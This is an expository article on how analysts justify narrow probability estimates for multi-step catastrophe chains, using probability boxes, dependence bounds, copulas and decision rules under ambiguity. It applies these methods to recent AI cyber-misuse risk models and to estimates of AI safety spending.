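Interior concentration sometimes reflects evidence. Engineers who have tested each of six safety devices 100 times can be confident that the chance of all six failing lies in a narrow range. An analyst who samples from six loose ranges also gets a narrow distribution, but without having tested anything. Four tests help tell these cases apart: checking where the step distributions came from, whether the uncertainties have separate sources, whether other reasonable distribution shapes give a similar result, and whether splitting or merging steps changes it.

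### Data or a calibration record

Suppose the engineers test each device 100 times with the earlier devices already disabled, and each device fails 39 times. If they start from a uniform distribution for each failure probability, Bayes' theorem gives a mean chain probability of 0.36% and a 90% range of about 0.2% to 0.6%. The engineers' distribution would have shifted upward if the devices had failed more often, while the log-uniform six-step chain, which has the same mean, would have the same distribution whatever the true step probabilities were.

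Judgements can also pass if the people making them have a good record on similar questions. For example, events that a forecaster gave a 40% chance should have happened about 40% of the time. A good record on elections is weak evidence that someone can judge the steps of an unprecedented catastrophe.

The six ranges from 0.1 to 1 fail this test because the analyst chose the log-uniform shape without data or a record. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) write in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* that simply assuming a distribution is probably the easiest way to get an input and the hardest to defend. A little data may not be enough to pass the test, because with one trial per step the starting distributions still affect the result more than the data do. This is how the false confidence described earlier arises.

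### Separate sources of uncertainty

Suppose a bridge collapses only if a storm exceeds a certain wind speed and the steel is weaker than its specification. The engineers estimate the first probability from weather records and the second from laboratory tests of steel samples. If they learned that strong winds are rarer than they thought, they would have no reason to change their estimate for the steel. They therefore have positive evidence that the two uncertainties are independent, which is a stronger basis for assuming independence than failing to think of a connection.

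Cyberattacks that use AI fail this test. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), reporting on a workshop of 22 experts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that AI abilities tend to rise together. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so someone who underestimates the system at one step is likely to underestimate it at others. Identical reactor parts fail the test for a similar reason, since an error in their shared failure rate affects the estimate for every part.

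An analyst can check whether the uncertainties in two steps are linked by asking an expert to imagine learning that the probability of step two is at the top of its range. If the expert would then raise the estimate for step three, the two uncertainties are not independent. If not, the expert should be able to explain why, because even a 5% chance of a common cause nearly doubles the mean of the log-uniform chain.

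### Other reasonable shapes

The result passes this test if the ranges are narrow enough. Suppose evidence shows that each of six step probabilities lies between 0.3 and 0.5. If these probabilities are independent, the mean chain probability is 0.41% for uniform distributions, 0.36% for log-uniform ones, and 0.32% for distributions that are uniform over the average number of attempts needed for a success. No distribution on these ranges can raise the chain probability above 1.6%, even if the step probabilities are dependent.

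When the ranges run from 0.1 to 1, the same three distribution shapes give means that differ by a factor of 100. If an analyst reports only the log-uniform result, that result reflects the choice of a logarithmic scale.

People can disagree about which shapes are reasonable, but a useful minimum is to include a distribution over the chance that each step fails to happen. The analyst should also try a shape with two peaks if the step depends on a single unknown fact.

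### Splitting and merging steps

Test data pass this test almost exactly. If a step happens in s of n trials, the variance of the logarithm of its estimated probability is roughly 1/s − 1/n. Suppose the engineers divide one device's failure into two parts. The first part happens in 62 of the 100 tests, and the second follows in 39 of those 62. The variances of the two parts add up to

(1/62 − 1/100) + (1/39 − 1/62) = 1/39 − 1/100

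which is the variance for the undivided step. Splitting the step adds no apparent precision because both descriptions use the same 100 tests.

The log-uniform chain fails this test badly. Splitting each of its six steps in two makes the chance of a risk above 10% about 160 times smaller. Merging the six original steps into three, each log-uniform between 0.01 and 1, raises that chance from 1 in 720 to 1 in 48.

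Dividing a chain into small, self-contained steps can be useful because, as Murray and colleagues note, experts find such steps easier to estimate and the detail shows where safeguards would help most. But a detailed chain can omit routes that an expert would have considered when judging the whole step. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for different parts, so that their combined answers describe no coherent scenario. These are reasons to compare several divisions, and if their results differ widely, the data have not settled the answer.

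### Building a probability box

An analyst whose chain fails these tests may still know more than the ends of the ranges. A *probability box* can represent that extra knowledge without specifying a single distribution. It sets upper and lower bounds on a *cumulative distribution*, the function that gives the chance that a quantity is at or below each value, and includes every distribution between those bounds.

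Suppose the analyst knows that a step probability lies between 0.1 and 1, and can justify a 50% chance that it is below 0.3. The chance that it is at or below 0.2 could then be anything from 0% to 50%, and the chance that it is at or below 0.6 could be anything from 50% to 100%. Calculating these limits at every value gives the probability box.

Ferson and colleagues show that intervals and ordinary distributions are both special cases of a probability box. For an interval, the upper bound jumps from 0 to 1 at the lowest value, and the lower bound does so at the highest. For a fully known distribution, the two bounds coincide. An analyst who knows a distribution's shape but not its exact parameters gets a box between these extremes. For example, if a uniform distribution starts somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2 and ends somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, the box runs from the cumulative distribution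 of a uniform distribution on [0.1, 0.6] to that of one on [0.2, 0.8].

The analyst can calculate with a box by cutting it into horizontal slices, each of which becomes an interval with a weight. The box with a median of 0.3 becomes two intervals, [0.1, 0.3] and [0.3, 1], each with a weight of one half.

If six steps have this box and are independent, there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations of lower and upper halves. The analyst multiplies the ends within each combination to bound the chain probability. If two steps are in their lower halves, the chain probability is at most 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. It can therefore exceed 10% only in the 7 combinations with at most one step in its lower half. The chance that it exceeds 10% is between 0 and 7/64, or about 11%.

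The log-uniform distribution has almost the same median, 0.32, but gives a chance of only 0.14%. Most of that extra confidence comes from how it spreads probability on each side of the median. If the analyst could also defend the distribution's quartiles, about 0.18, 0.32 and 0.56, the upper limit would fall from 11% to 2.1%. Each further judgement lowers the limit, so readers can see how much of the final confidence depends on that judgement.

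Boxes can also lose information. Ferson and colleagues give the example of a number that is either below 0.1 or above 0.9. It has the same box as a number that could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the gap in the middle disappears. In *Comparing methods for joint objective and subjective uncertainty propagation*, Baudrit and Dubois (2005) warn that a box can be very imprecise when its bounds are far apart, and that it generally includes more distributions than the set used to build it.

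### When the dependence is unknown

The 11% limit still assumes that the steps are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of a chain probability above 10% could be as high as 60%. This would happen if, in 60% of cases, exactly one step were in its lower half, with a value of 0.3, and the other five were certain, while in the remaining 40% all six were in their lower halves. If each step were equally likely to be the single low one, each would be in its lower half exactly half the time, as the median requires.

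Williamson and Downs published a general method for such calculations in 1990. It uses limits on joint probabilities that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet described in 1935. For any two events E and F,

max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F))

and the chance that at least one of them happens is at most P(E) + P(F).

Ferson's earlier example, the product of two lognormally distributed quantities A and B, shows how the method works. A has a median of 2 and a standard deviation of about 10% of its mean, and B has a median of 5 and a standard deviation of about 20% of its mean. Their product exceeds 14 in 6.5% of cases if A and B are independent, and in 0 to 25% of cases if their dependence is unknown.

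The upper limit comes from a simple observation. If AB is greater than 14, then for any number x, either A is greater than x or B is greater than 14/x. Therefore

P(AB > 14) ≤ P(A > x) + P(B > 14/x)

This holds for every x, so the analyst can use whichever x gives the lowest total. The lowest total comes from an x of about 2.32. A exceeds 2.32 about 7% of the time, and B exceeds 14/2.32, or 6.03, about 17% of the time. The total is about 24%, close to the 25% that Ferson reports. Full positive dependence would give only about 13%, because it pairs the highest values of A with high values of B, which makes those products far larger than 14 instead of putting more products above 14.

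For two quantities, these limits are the best possible. For longer chains, multiplying the quantities two at a time can give limits that are much too wide. In the chain of six log-uniform steps, the true upper limit on the chance that the chain's probability is at least 10% is 1/3, but multiplying in pairs gives a useless limit of 100%. This happens because the box from the first multiplication contains the worst case at every threshold. No single dependence produces all those worst cases at once, but the next multiplication allows them to occur together.

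Baudrit and Dubois describe an alternative that considers all the quantities together. It cuts each distribution into slices and treats the weight of every combination of slices as an unknown. The weights must reproduce each quantity's own distribution. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the weights that make the event of interest most or least likely. They report that this matches Williamson and Downs's method for two quantities but differs for more than two. The amount of computation grows quickly, since six steps with ten slices each have a million combinations.

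### Nested sampling and copulas

*Nested Monte Carlo*, also called two-level or second-order Monte Carlo, runs one sampling loop inside another. In a study of a machine, the outer loop might draw a possible failure rate, since the engineers don't know the true one. For each rate, the inner loop simulates thousands of years of operation to represent chance. This produces a separate distribution for each failure rate, which keeps uncertainty about the rate separate from chance.

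In a catastrophe chain, an analyst can vary the assumptions in the outer loop and draw the step probabilities in the inner loop. Suppose the analyst is unsure whether the six step probabilities are uniform or log-uniform, and thinks the chance of a common cause that puts all six at the same percentile is between 0 and 20%. The mean chain probability is 0.36% with log-uniform steps and no common cause, and 5.4% with uniform steps and a 20% chance of a common cause. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the assumptions matter. Averaging over a distribution on the assumptions would again produce a single number that depended on that distribution.

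Ferson notes that nested simulation can handle uncertainty about the model itself if there are only a few possible models, but the work multiplies with the number of choices. Nested simulation also covers only the possibilities the analyst puts into the outer loop.

A *copula* is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint distribution with a chosen dependence. For two steps, C(u, v) is the chance that the first is at or below its percentile u and the second is at or below its percentile v. C(u, v) equals uv under independence and min(u, v) under full positive dependence. Changing the copula changes how the steps combine but not either step's own distribution.

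The most common copula is the *Gaussian copula*, which links the steps as if they were two correlated bell curves. It can seriously understate how often extreme values occur together. Suppose two steps have a correlation of 0.1 between their percentiles. If the correlation comes from a 10% chance of a common cause, both steps are in the top 1% of their distributions in about 11 cases out of 10,000. A Gaussian copula with the same correlation gives about 2 in 10,000, and independence gives 1 in 10,000. An analyst who uses a copula therefore needs to justify its form as well as the correlation.

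### Knowing only the means

Another approach is to keep every second-order distribution that fits the evidence and report the range of answers they give. Suppose each step probability could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. The analyst has good grounds for putting its mean between 0.3 and 0.5 but makes no claim about the shape of the distributions.

If the uncertainties are independent, the mean chain probability lies between 0.3⁶ and 0.5⁶, or 0.07% and 1.6%. This limits the probability of a one-off catastrophe to 1.6% without assuming any shape for the distributions.

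The limit on the chance of a high chain probability is much weaker. If the mean is at most 1.6%, the chance that the chain probability is 10% or more is at most 16%, because any greater chance would raise the mean above 1.6%. The evidence so far therefore does not support the log-uniform chain's figure of 1 in 720 for that chance.

Without independence, the mean can reach 44%. The worst case occurs when all six steps are 1 with probability 4/9 and all are 0.1 otherwise. Each step then has a mean of 4/9 × 1 + 5/9 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the whole chain is certain 4/9 of the time.

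No other arrangement can give a higher mean. As before, the product of six numbers is at most the average of their sixth powers. The graph of p⁶ curves upward, so between 0.1 and 1 it lies below the straight line that joins its two ends:

p⁶ ≤ 10⁻⁶ + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × (p − 0.1)/0.9

Averaging both sides with a mean of 0.5 for p gives at most 4/9, or 44%.

The lower limit also moves, though by less in absolute terms. If high values on some steps go with low values on others, the mean can fall to 0.004%.

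| What the analyst assumes about dependence | Mean chain probability | Highest possible chance of a chain probability of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| The uncertainties are independent | 0.07% to 1.6% | No more than 16% |
| Nothing | 0.004% to 44% | 69% |

### Absurd forms of dependence

A critic can object that the 44% comes from an absurd scenario, in which the probabilities of six different steps are either all 0.1 or all 1. No sensible person gives that scenario much weight. If an analysis includes every mathematically possible dependence, its limits reflect what a mathematician can construct more than how the world works.

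The objection is right that 44% is a poor best estimate. But the range from 0.004% to 44% excludes only the values that the evidence about the means rules out. Anyone who finds part of the range absurd can give a reason to exclude that part and recalculate the limits. Independence, the critic's alternative, is only one of infinitely many possible dependences, and it gives one of the lower answers.

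Some exclusions help much more than others. Suppose the analyst can show that the steps never offset one another, so any relationship between them is positive. The lower limit rises from 0.004% to 0.07%, but the upper limit stays at 44%. Now suppose the analyst thinks there is at most a 10% chance of any common cause, and that the six means stay between 0.3 and 0.5 whether or not there is one. The highest possible mean is then

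0.1 × 44.4% + 0.9 × 1.6% ≈ 5.9%

The 10% is also a judgement, and it may be no better supported than the assumption of independence it replaces. But it is visible, so someone who prefers 20% can immediately see that the limit becomes about 10%. Ferson similarly recommends that analysts openly discuss any assumption they make only to keep the calculation manageable, and admit that this is its purpose.

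### The AI risk models of December 2025

The methodology that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 is a good test case because it uses both expert ranges and Monte Carlo sampling. They acknowledge that to be very confident in an overall safety claim, an analyst has to be extremely confident in each of the claims it rests on. They believe that combining confidence ranges by Monte Carlo simulation can still support overall claims with high confidence. That confidence is justified only if the narrowing produced by the simulation reflects evidence.

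Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the methodology to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model estimates annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. To estimate the probability of success, they divide an attack into up to 14 tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue.

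Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the quantities in one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For each quantity, they considered AI systems at five levels of ability, defined by the hardest task the system could solve in a standard set of tests. They discussed and then revised their answers. For the other eight models, the researchers used an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts.

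The researchers fit a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each expert's best guess and range for a probability. They use a stretched version for quantities such as damage, with a mean of

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

### Dependence within one expert's answers

Each Monte Carlo draw takes all its values from one expert, but this does not link that expert's uncertainties about different steps. Suppose an expert thinks three steps each have a probability of either 0.2 or 0.6, equally likely, depending on how good the attackers' AI is. Drawing the three values separately gives a mean probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%, that all three steps happen. Drawing them together gives the average of 0.2³ and 0.6³, or 11.2%.

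The models deal with part of this problem by making all the estimates conditional on the AI system's test score, so the estimates share one important cause. The methodology also allows an analyst to add another shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a separate part of the model. Murray and colleagues mention copulas and nested Monte Carlo as possible extensions but leave both out for simplicity.

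The researchers also ask for the probability that each tactic succeeds given that the previous one did. This can capture the remaining dependence if experts revise their view of the attacker after each success. But the chain rule requires conditioning on all the earlier tactics. Conditioning on the previous one is enough only if it could not have succeeded without the others, or if the others would provide no further information. Murray and colleagues say their order of tactics need not match the order of events in an attack, so the first condition may not always hold.

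Dependence also affects the other parts of the models. Murray and colleagues note that attacks with a better chance of success may attract more attackers, and say they do not measure this relationship. If so, multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success would understate the expected damage. Where attackers can use any of several routes, assuming independence can instead overstate the risk. If two routes each have a 30% chance of success, at least one succeeds 51% of the time when they are independent, but only 30% when they always succeed or fail together.

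### What the models found

In seven of the nine models, attackers with the best AI systems of late 2025 caused more expected damage than attackers without AI. The estimates were even higher for a hypothetical AI system that could reliably solve every task in both sets of tests. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

In two models, the AI systems of the time surprisingly reduced expected damage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder very capable attackers, but the researchers also attributed the result to the shape of the distributions. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for attacks with AI than for attacks without it, which lowered the means.

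For example, suppose one expert puts the most likely damage at $10 million, with limits of $1 million and $100 million. The formula gives a mean of $23.5 million. If another expert keeps the same best guess but narrows the limits to $5 million and $20 million, the mean falls by more than half, to $10.8 million. A result that depends this much on the width and symmetry of the ranges fails the test of trying other reasonable distribution shapes.

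The human and simulated experts also differed in the one model that both estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Their distribution was so skewed that its mean, the expected damage, lay above the middle half of the draws.

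The experts' ranges for the effect of AI have no calibration record. Murray and colleagues state that no objective data connect a test score to a change in real attacks. They checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges far more than others. The whole group could still be wrong, because the check only compares each expert's guesses with the group's average.

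The estimates for attacks without AI are better supported because they draw on incident reports and other historical data. In one experiment, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that a reviewer can catch bad estimates in a familiar field, but the experiment involved one person and did not test how often an expert's ranges contain the true value.

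### Recommendations from 2026

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters and that the assumption "is rarely justified". They explain that modellers keep making it because each correlation needs an estimate, and the uncertainty in those estimates can defeat the purpose of including the correlations. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45. The workshop's participants therefore doubted that more complicated models are worthwhile when data are scarce.

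An analyst can crudely test whether the independence assumption matters by varying the probability of one common cause. This requires only one extra number, whereas a six-step chain has 15 pairwise correlations to estimate. The analyst can keep the model simple if the result barely changes, but should investigate the common cause if it changes a great deal.

The workshop favoured using several models with different structures and comparing their results. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between such models should increase confidence, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. This works only if the models differ in the assumptions that could be wrong. Ten models that all treat the steps as independent could agree closely and all be wrong because the steps are dependent.

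Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the evidence for every assumption, so that modellers know what to revise when they get new information. When a model can't be checked against actual catastrophes, they suggest testing individual parts. For example, researchers could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers and compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. This would help a chain pass the test of data, although separate experiments on each step would not show whether errors in different steps are related.

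Kutej and Rass recommend choosing a method based on the kind of uncertainty, the quality of the data and the decision being made. When there are enough reliable data for probability distributions, they advise analysts to state their assumptions, such as independence and distribution shape, and to check how much the results depend on them. When much is unknown but the decision requires numbers, they prefer methods that combine probability with other ways of representing incomplete knowledge. They present this advice as a guide that still needs testing in practice.

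Their review omits probability boxes from its main comparison because it focuses on methods in common use. For an analyst with mostly ignorance and little data, it suggests expert elicitation, fuzzy logic or *evidence theory*, which gives weights to sets of values instead of single values. Evidence theory uses almost the same calculation as probability boxes, since the weighted intervals that Ferson and colleagues cut from a probability box are one of its standard forms.

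## What each method tells a decision maker

A decision maker has to act even if the evidence supports a wide range of probabilities. Suppose the six-step catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a government that values every dollar equally can remove the risk entirely with a safeguard that costs $1 billion, or 1% of the loss.

A government that maximises expected value buys the safeguard if the mean chain probability is above 1%. With six independent log-uniform steps, the mean is 0.36%, so the expected loss is about $360 million and the government declines. If it allows for a 10% chance of a common cause, the mean rises to 1.04% and it buys. The decision changes when the chance of a common cause reaches about 9.3%, and nobody could estimate that chance precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 9.3%.

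The interval alone doesn't show whether to buy the safeguard, because it puts the expected loss between $100,000 and $100 billion, a range that includes the safeguard's price. An interval is enough only when it falls entirely on one side of the threshold. For example, if the evidence capped the probability of every step at 0.46, the chain probability would be at most 0.95%, and declining the safeguard would be right for every value in the range.

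### When the distribution decides

Calculating an expected value requires a single distribution, and the choice of distribution can determine the decision. If the steps are independent, a uniform distribution for each gives a mean of 2.8%, so the government buys. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives a simpler case, in which a coin's chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays $4 on tails, another pays $4 on heads, and a mixed bet pays $3 on heads and $2 on tails. Which bet has the highest expected value depends on the number chosen from that range. It is the tails bet if the chance of heads is below 40%, the mixed bet if it is between 40% and two-thirds, and the heads bet if it is above two-thirds.

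This sensitivity matters in real estimates. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) draws the risk of extinction from a uniform distribution between 0% and 2%, draws four other uncertain quantities, and finds the best level of spending for each draw. These levels average more than 8% of GDP a year, although some draws with a low risk and ineffective spending justify no spending. Each level would be right if the government knew the values in that draw, but it has to choose one level without knowing them.

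Jones also gives a rule of thumb in which safety spending is proportional to the risk. Under this rule, a 1% risk justifies safety spending equal to about 1.8% of consumption. If the risk had a log-uniform distribution from 0.01% to 2%, its mean would be 0.38%, and the rule would justify spending only 0.7% of consumption.

A defender of expected value can reply that declining the safeguard also implies a view of the risk. A government that declines it and cares only about average losses is acting as if the mean were below 1%. It doesn't need to know the mean exactly, only whether it is above 1%. If the steps are independent and have equal means, this depends on whether each step's mean is above 0.46. Judging that is easier than choosing a whole distribution, though there may not be enough evidence to do that either.

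### Judging by the worst case

*Maxmin expected utility* is a rule for decision makers who have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. They calculate each option's expected utility under every probability in the set and choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If the set is the full interval, the worst case without the safeguard is a certain loss of $100 billion, and the worst case with it is a loss of $1 billion. The government therefore buys the safeguard, and would do so at any price below $100 billion.

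The best-known argument for such rules comes from an example by Daniel Ellsberg, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue explains both choices, since the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely. Maxmin explains both because it compares the bets by their worst cases. A bet on red wins a third of the time, while a bet on blue may never win. A bet on "not red" wins two-thirds of the time, while a bet on "not blue" may win only a third of the time. Another explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged the urn.

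The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 which preferences lead to this rule. Besides standard conditions such as consistent rankings, the preferences must meet two others. Mixing two equally good options must never make the result worse, and mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome must not change which is better. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if applying maxmin to some set of probabilities.

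The main objection is that an arbitrary endpoint can control the choice. The government declines if the analyst caps every step at 0.46 but buys if the cap is 0.47, because the worst-case probability of catastrophe is then 1.08%. It buys even if it thinks values that high are very unlikely. The rule also works poorly when every option could end in disaster. If the government cannot rule out that the safeguard would itself cause the catastrophe, its worst-case loss is $101 billion if it buys and $100 billion if it declines, so it declines, however unlikely the safeguard is to cause the catastrophe.

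A supporter can reply that the set should contain only the probabilities the evidence leaves open. If the evidence puts each step's mean between 0.3 and 0.5 and supports treating the steps as independent, the highest probability of catastrophe in the set is 1.6%. The government still buys, but would pay at most $1.6 billion. This makes the rule more sensible, but someone still has to decide where the set ends and can check whether moving the ends within reason changes the choice.

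### Weighting the best and worst cases

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is less pessimistic. It gives the worst case a weight h and the best case a weight of 1 − h, then compares the weighted averages. Without the safeguard, the weighted loss is

h × $100 billion + (1 − h) × $100,000

The government buys if this exceeds $1 billion, which happens when h is above about 1%. With equal weights on the two cases, it would pay up to $50 billion.

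When the range runs almost from 0 to 1, h acts as the probability of the catastrophe. A government that sets h at 1% or 50% makes the same choice as one that believes the risk is 1% or 50%, but without having to defend that belief. The choice of h matters less when the range is narrower. If the probability of every step lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the chain probability is between 0.07% and 12%, and the government buys if h is above about 8%.

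### Allowing more than one answer

A more permissive rule, *E-admissibility*, allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Buying is best if the risk is above 1% and declining is best if it is below, so the rule allows both. A looser rule, *maximality*, excludes an option only if a single alternative beats it under every probability in the set. The two rules always agree when there are only two options.

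E-admissibility and maximality can disagree when there are more than two options. Troffaes's example also includes a bet that pays $2.35 whichever way the coin lands. E-admissibility excludes this bet because it is never the best choice: either the tails bet or the mixed bet always has an expected value of at least $2.40. Maximality allows it because no single bet beats it at every possible chance of heads. Maxmin selects it because its lowest expected value is higher than that of any other single bet. Yet choosing the tails bet 20% of the time and the mixed bet 80% of the time has an expected value of $2.40 whatever the coin's bias.

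In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note that maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility agree with expected value when the set contains only one probability. Under maximality and E-admissibility, the more permissive rules, narrowing the set can only remove options. Maxmin usually gives a single answer even under complete ignorance, which is convenient but hides how little the evidence contributed.

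The permissive rules can also allow a series of choices that makes no sense as a whole. Suppose the safeguard requires two payments of $500 million and works only after both. The rules allow the government to make the first payment, because buying the safeguard is best if the risk is above 1%. They then allow it to stop before the second, because stopping at that point is best if the risk is below 0.5%. The government would then have spent $500 million without getting a working safeguard, which is worse than never starting, whatever the risk.

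The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar problem to argue against imprecise probabilities. One bet on a coin toss loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5, but someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias may refuse each in turn. Elga argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both, but later accepted that at least one does. In the safeguard case, the government can avoid the problem by judging whole plans in advance. "Pay once and stop" is worse than "never pay" under every probability, so even maximality excludes it.

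### The smooth ambiguity model

None of these rules considers how likely the different values in the set are. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose one that does. Economists use *ambiguity* to mean uncertainty about what the probabilities are. The model values an option at

V = E_μ[φ(E_π[u])]

The decision maker first calculates the option's expected utility, E_π[u], under each possible probability π. They then apply a function φ to each expected utility and average the results, weighted by μ, the second-order distribution over the possible probabilities.

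If φ is a straight line, only the mean of the second-order distribution matters, as with ordinary expected value. If φ curves downward, bad values of expected utility count for more than good ones. The decision maker then dislikes spread in the second-order distribution even when its mean stays the same, which Klibanoff and colleagues call ambiguity aversion. They derive one particular form for people whose aversion is constant:

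φ(x) = −(1/a) × e^(−ax)

A larger a means more aversion. If the catastrophe has a utility of −1 and the safeguard's cost a utility of −0.01, declining has an expected utility of −p when the chain probability is p. The decision maker then treats the whole distribution of p as equivalent to a known risk of

r = (1/a) × ln(mean(e^(ap)))

and buys if r is above 1%.

With an aversion level of a = 3, a decision maker who thinks the catastrophe is equally likely to be impossible or certain treats it as being as bad as a known risk of 79%. An expected-value maximiser would treat it as a 50% risk. The table applies a = 3 to different beliefs about the chain.

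| Belief about the six steps | Mean chain probability | Equivalent known risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is exactly 0.391 | 0.36% | 0.36% | Decline |
| Independent and log-uniform | 0.36% | 0.37% | Decline |
| Independent, each either certain or impossible | 0.36% | 2.2% | Buy |
| Log-uniform, with a 5% chance of a common cause | 0.70% | 1.3% | Buy |
| Log-uniform, with a 10% chance of a common cause | 1.04% | 2.3% | Buy |

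The first three beliefs have the same mean, but the third leads to a different choice, so the concentration of probability inside the interval directly affects the decision. In the independent log-uniform chain, high values are so rare that aversion to ambiguity barely changes the answer. At a = 10, an even chance that catastrophe is impossible or certain is as bad as a known risk of 93%, yet the chain's equivalent risk is only 0.43%. If the concentration comes from an unsupported assumption of independence, ambiguity aversion gives almost no protection against that mistake.

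As a grows without limit, r approaches the highest possible chain probability, so maxmin is the extreme case of the smooth model. Klibanoff and colleagues consider it an advantage over maxmin that the smooth model separates belief from caution. In maxmin, a wider set could reflect either less knowledge or more caution, and there is no way to tell which. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, disputes that the smooth model achieves this separation and argues that its foundations are problematic.

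The model relies on preferences between bets on which probability is correct, but nobody could settle such a bet for a one-off catastrophe. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that the bets can be about observable facts that determine which probability to use. This works for an analyst who can name such facts, but not for one who has only six ranges.

### Paying for research first

The government can also pay for research before choosing. The *expected value of perfect information* is the average amount it would save by learning the true chain probability first. Real research rarely removes all uncertainty, so this is an upper limit on what the research is worth.

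With the independent log-uniform chain, a government that maximises expected value and does no research declines to buy. But about 8% of the distribution lies above 1%, where buying would have been better. Averaged over the whole distribution, avoiding those mistakes is worth $119 million.

| Belief about the six steps | Choice without research | Value of learning the chain probability |
|---|---|---|
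| Each is exactly 0.391 | Decline | $0 |
| Independent and log-uniform | Decline | $119 million |
| Independent, each either certain or impossible | Decline | $353 million |
| Log-uniform, with a 10% chance of a common cause | Buy | $745 million |

The catastrophe's mean probability is 0.36% under each of the first three beliefs, yet research is worth nothing under one and $353 million under another. A wide spread can therefore justify research even when the mean is too small to justify the safeguard. Under the last belief, the true risk is below 1% in 89% of cases, so research is valuable mainly because it would probably show that the safeguard is unnecessary.

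*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies the same idea to global catastrophes. In a deliberately simple model, governments can spend $7.5 billion on tracking and deflecting asteroids or $1.8 trillion on storing food for everyone, which would also help after a nuclear war. Storing food reduces more risk per dollar on average, but the model gives a 20% chance that the asteroid program is the better buy. Barrett estimates the value of perfect information at $2 billion.

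For someone with a single probability distribution, free information never makes decisions worse on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this can fail for someone with a set of probabilities. Suppose a fair coin has a claim you know nothing about written on one side and its denial on the other. Whoever wrote them knew which was true and put it on the heads side, but you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability of heads is exactly 50%. After the toss, you see either the claim or its denial facing up, and the coin landed heads only if that statement is true. Your probability of heads is now your probability that the statement is true, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone using maxmin would pay up to 50 cents for a $1 ticket on heads before looking and nothing afterwards, so they might pay to avoid looking. Some philosophers think a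 weaker version of the usual result still holds.

A government that can't study the whole chain has to choose which steps to investigate. If the log-uniform steps are independent, learning the exact probability of any one of them is worth nothing, because even if that step turned out to be certain, the mean for the chain would rise only to 0.91% and the government would still decline. Learning the exact probabilities of two steps is worth $24 million.

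With a 10% chance of a common cause, learning one step's probability is worth $566 million, because the government would then buy the safeguard only if that probability were above about 0.61. Learning whether the common cause exists is worth $579 million, even if no step is measured. A government that wrongly assumes independence would therefore reject both the safeguard and the studies most likely to change its mind.

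Research on a few steps can also be enough for a maxmin government, which judges by the worst case. If the research showed that any three of the six probabilities were below 0.2, the chain probability would be below 0.8% whatever the other three were, and even this government would decline.
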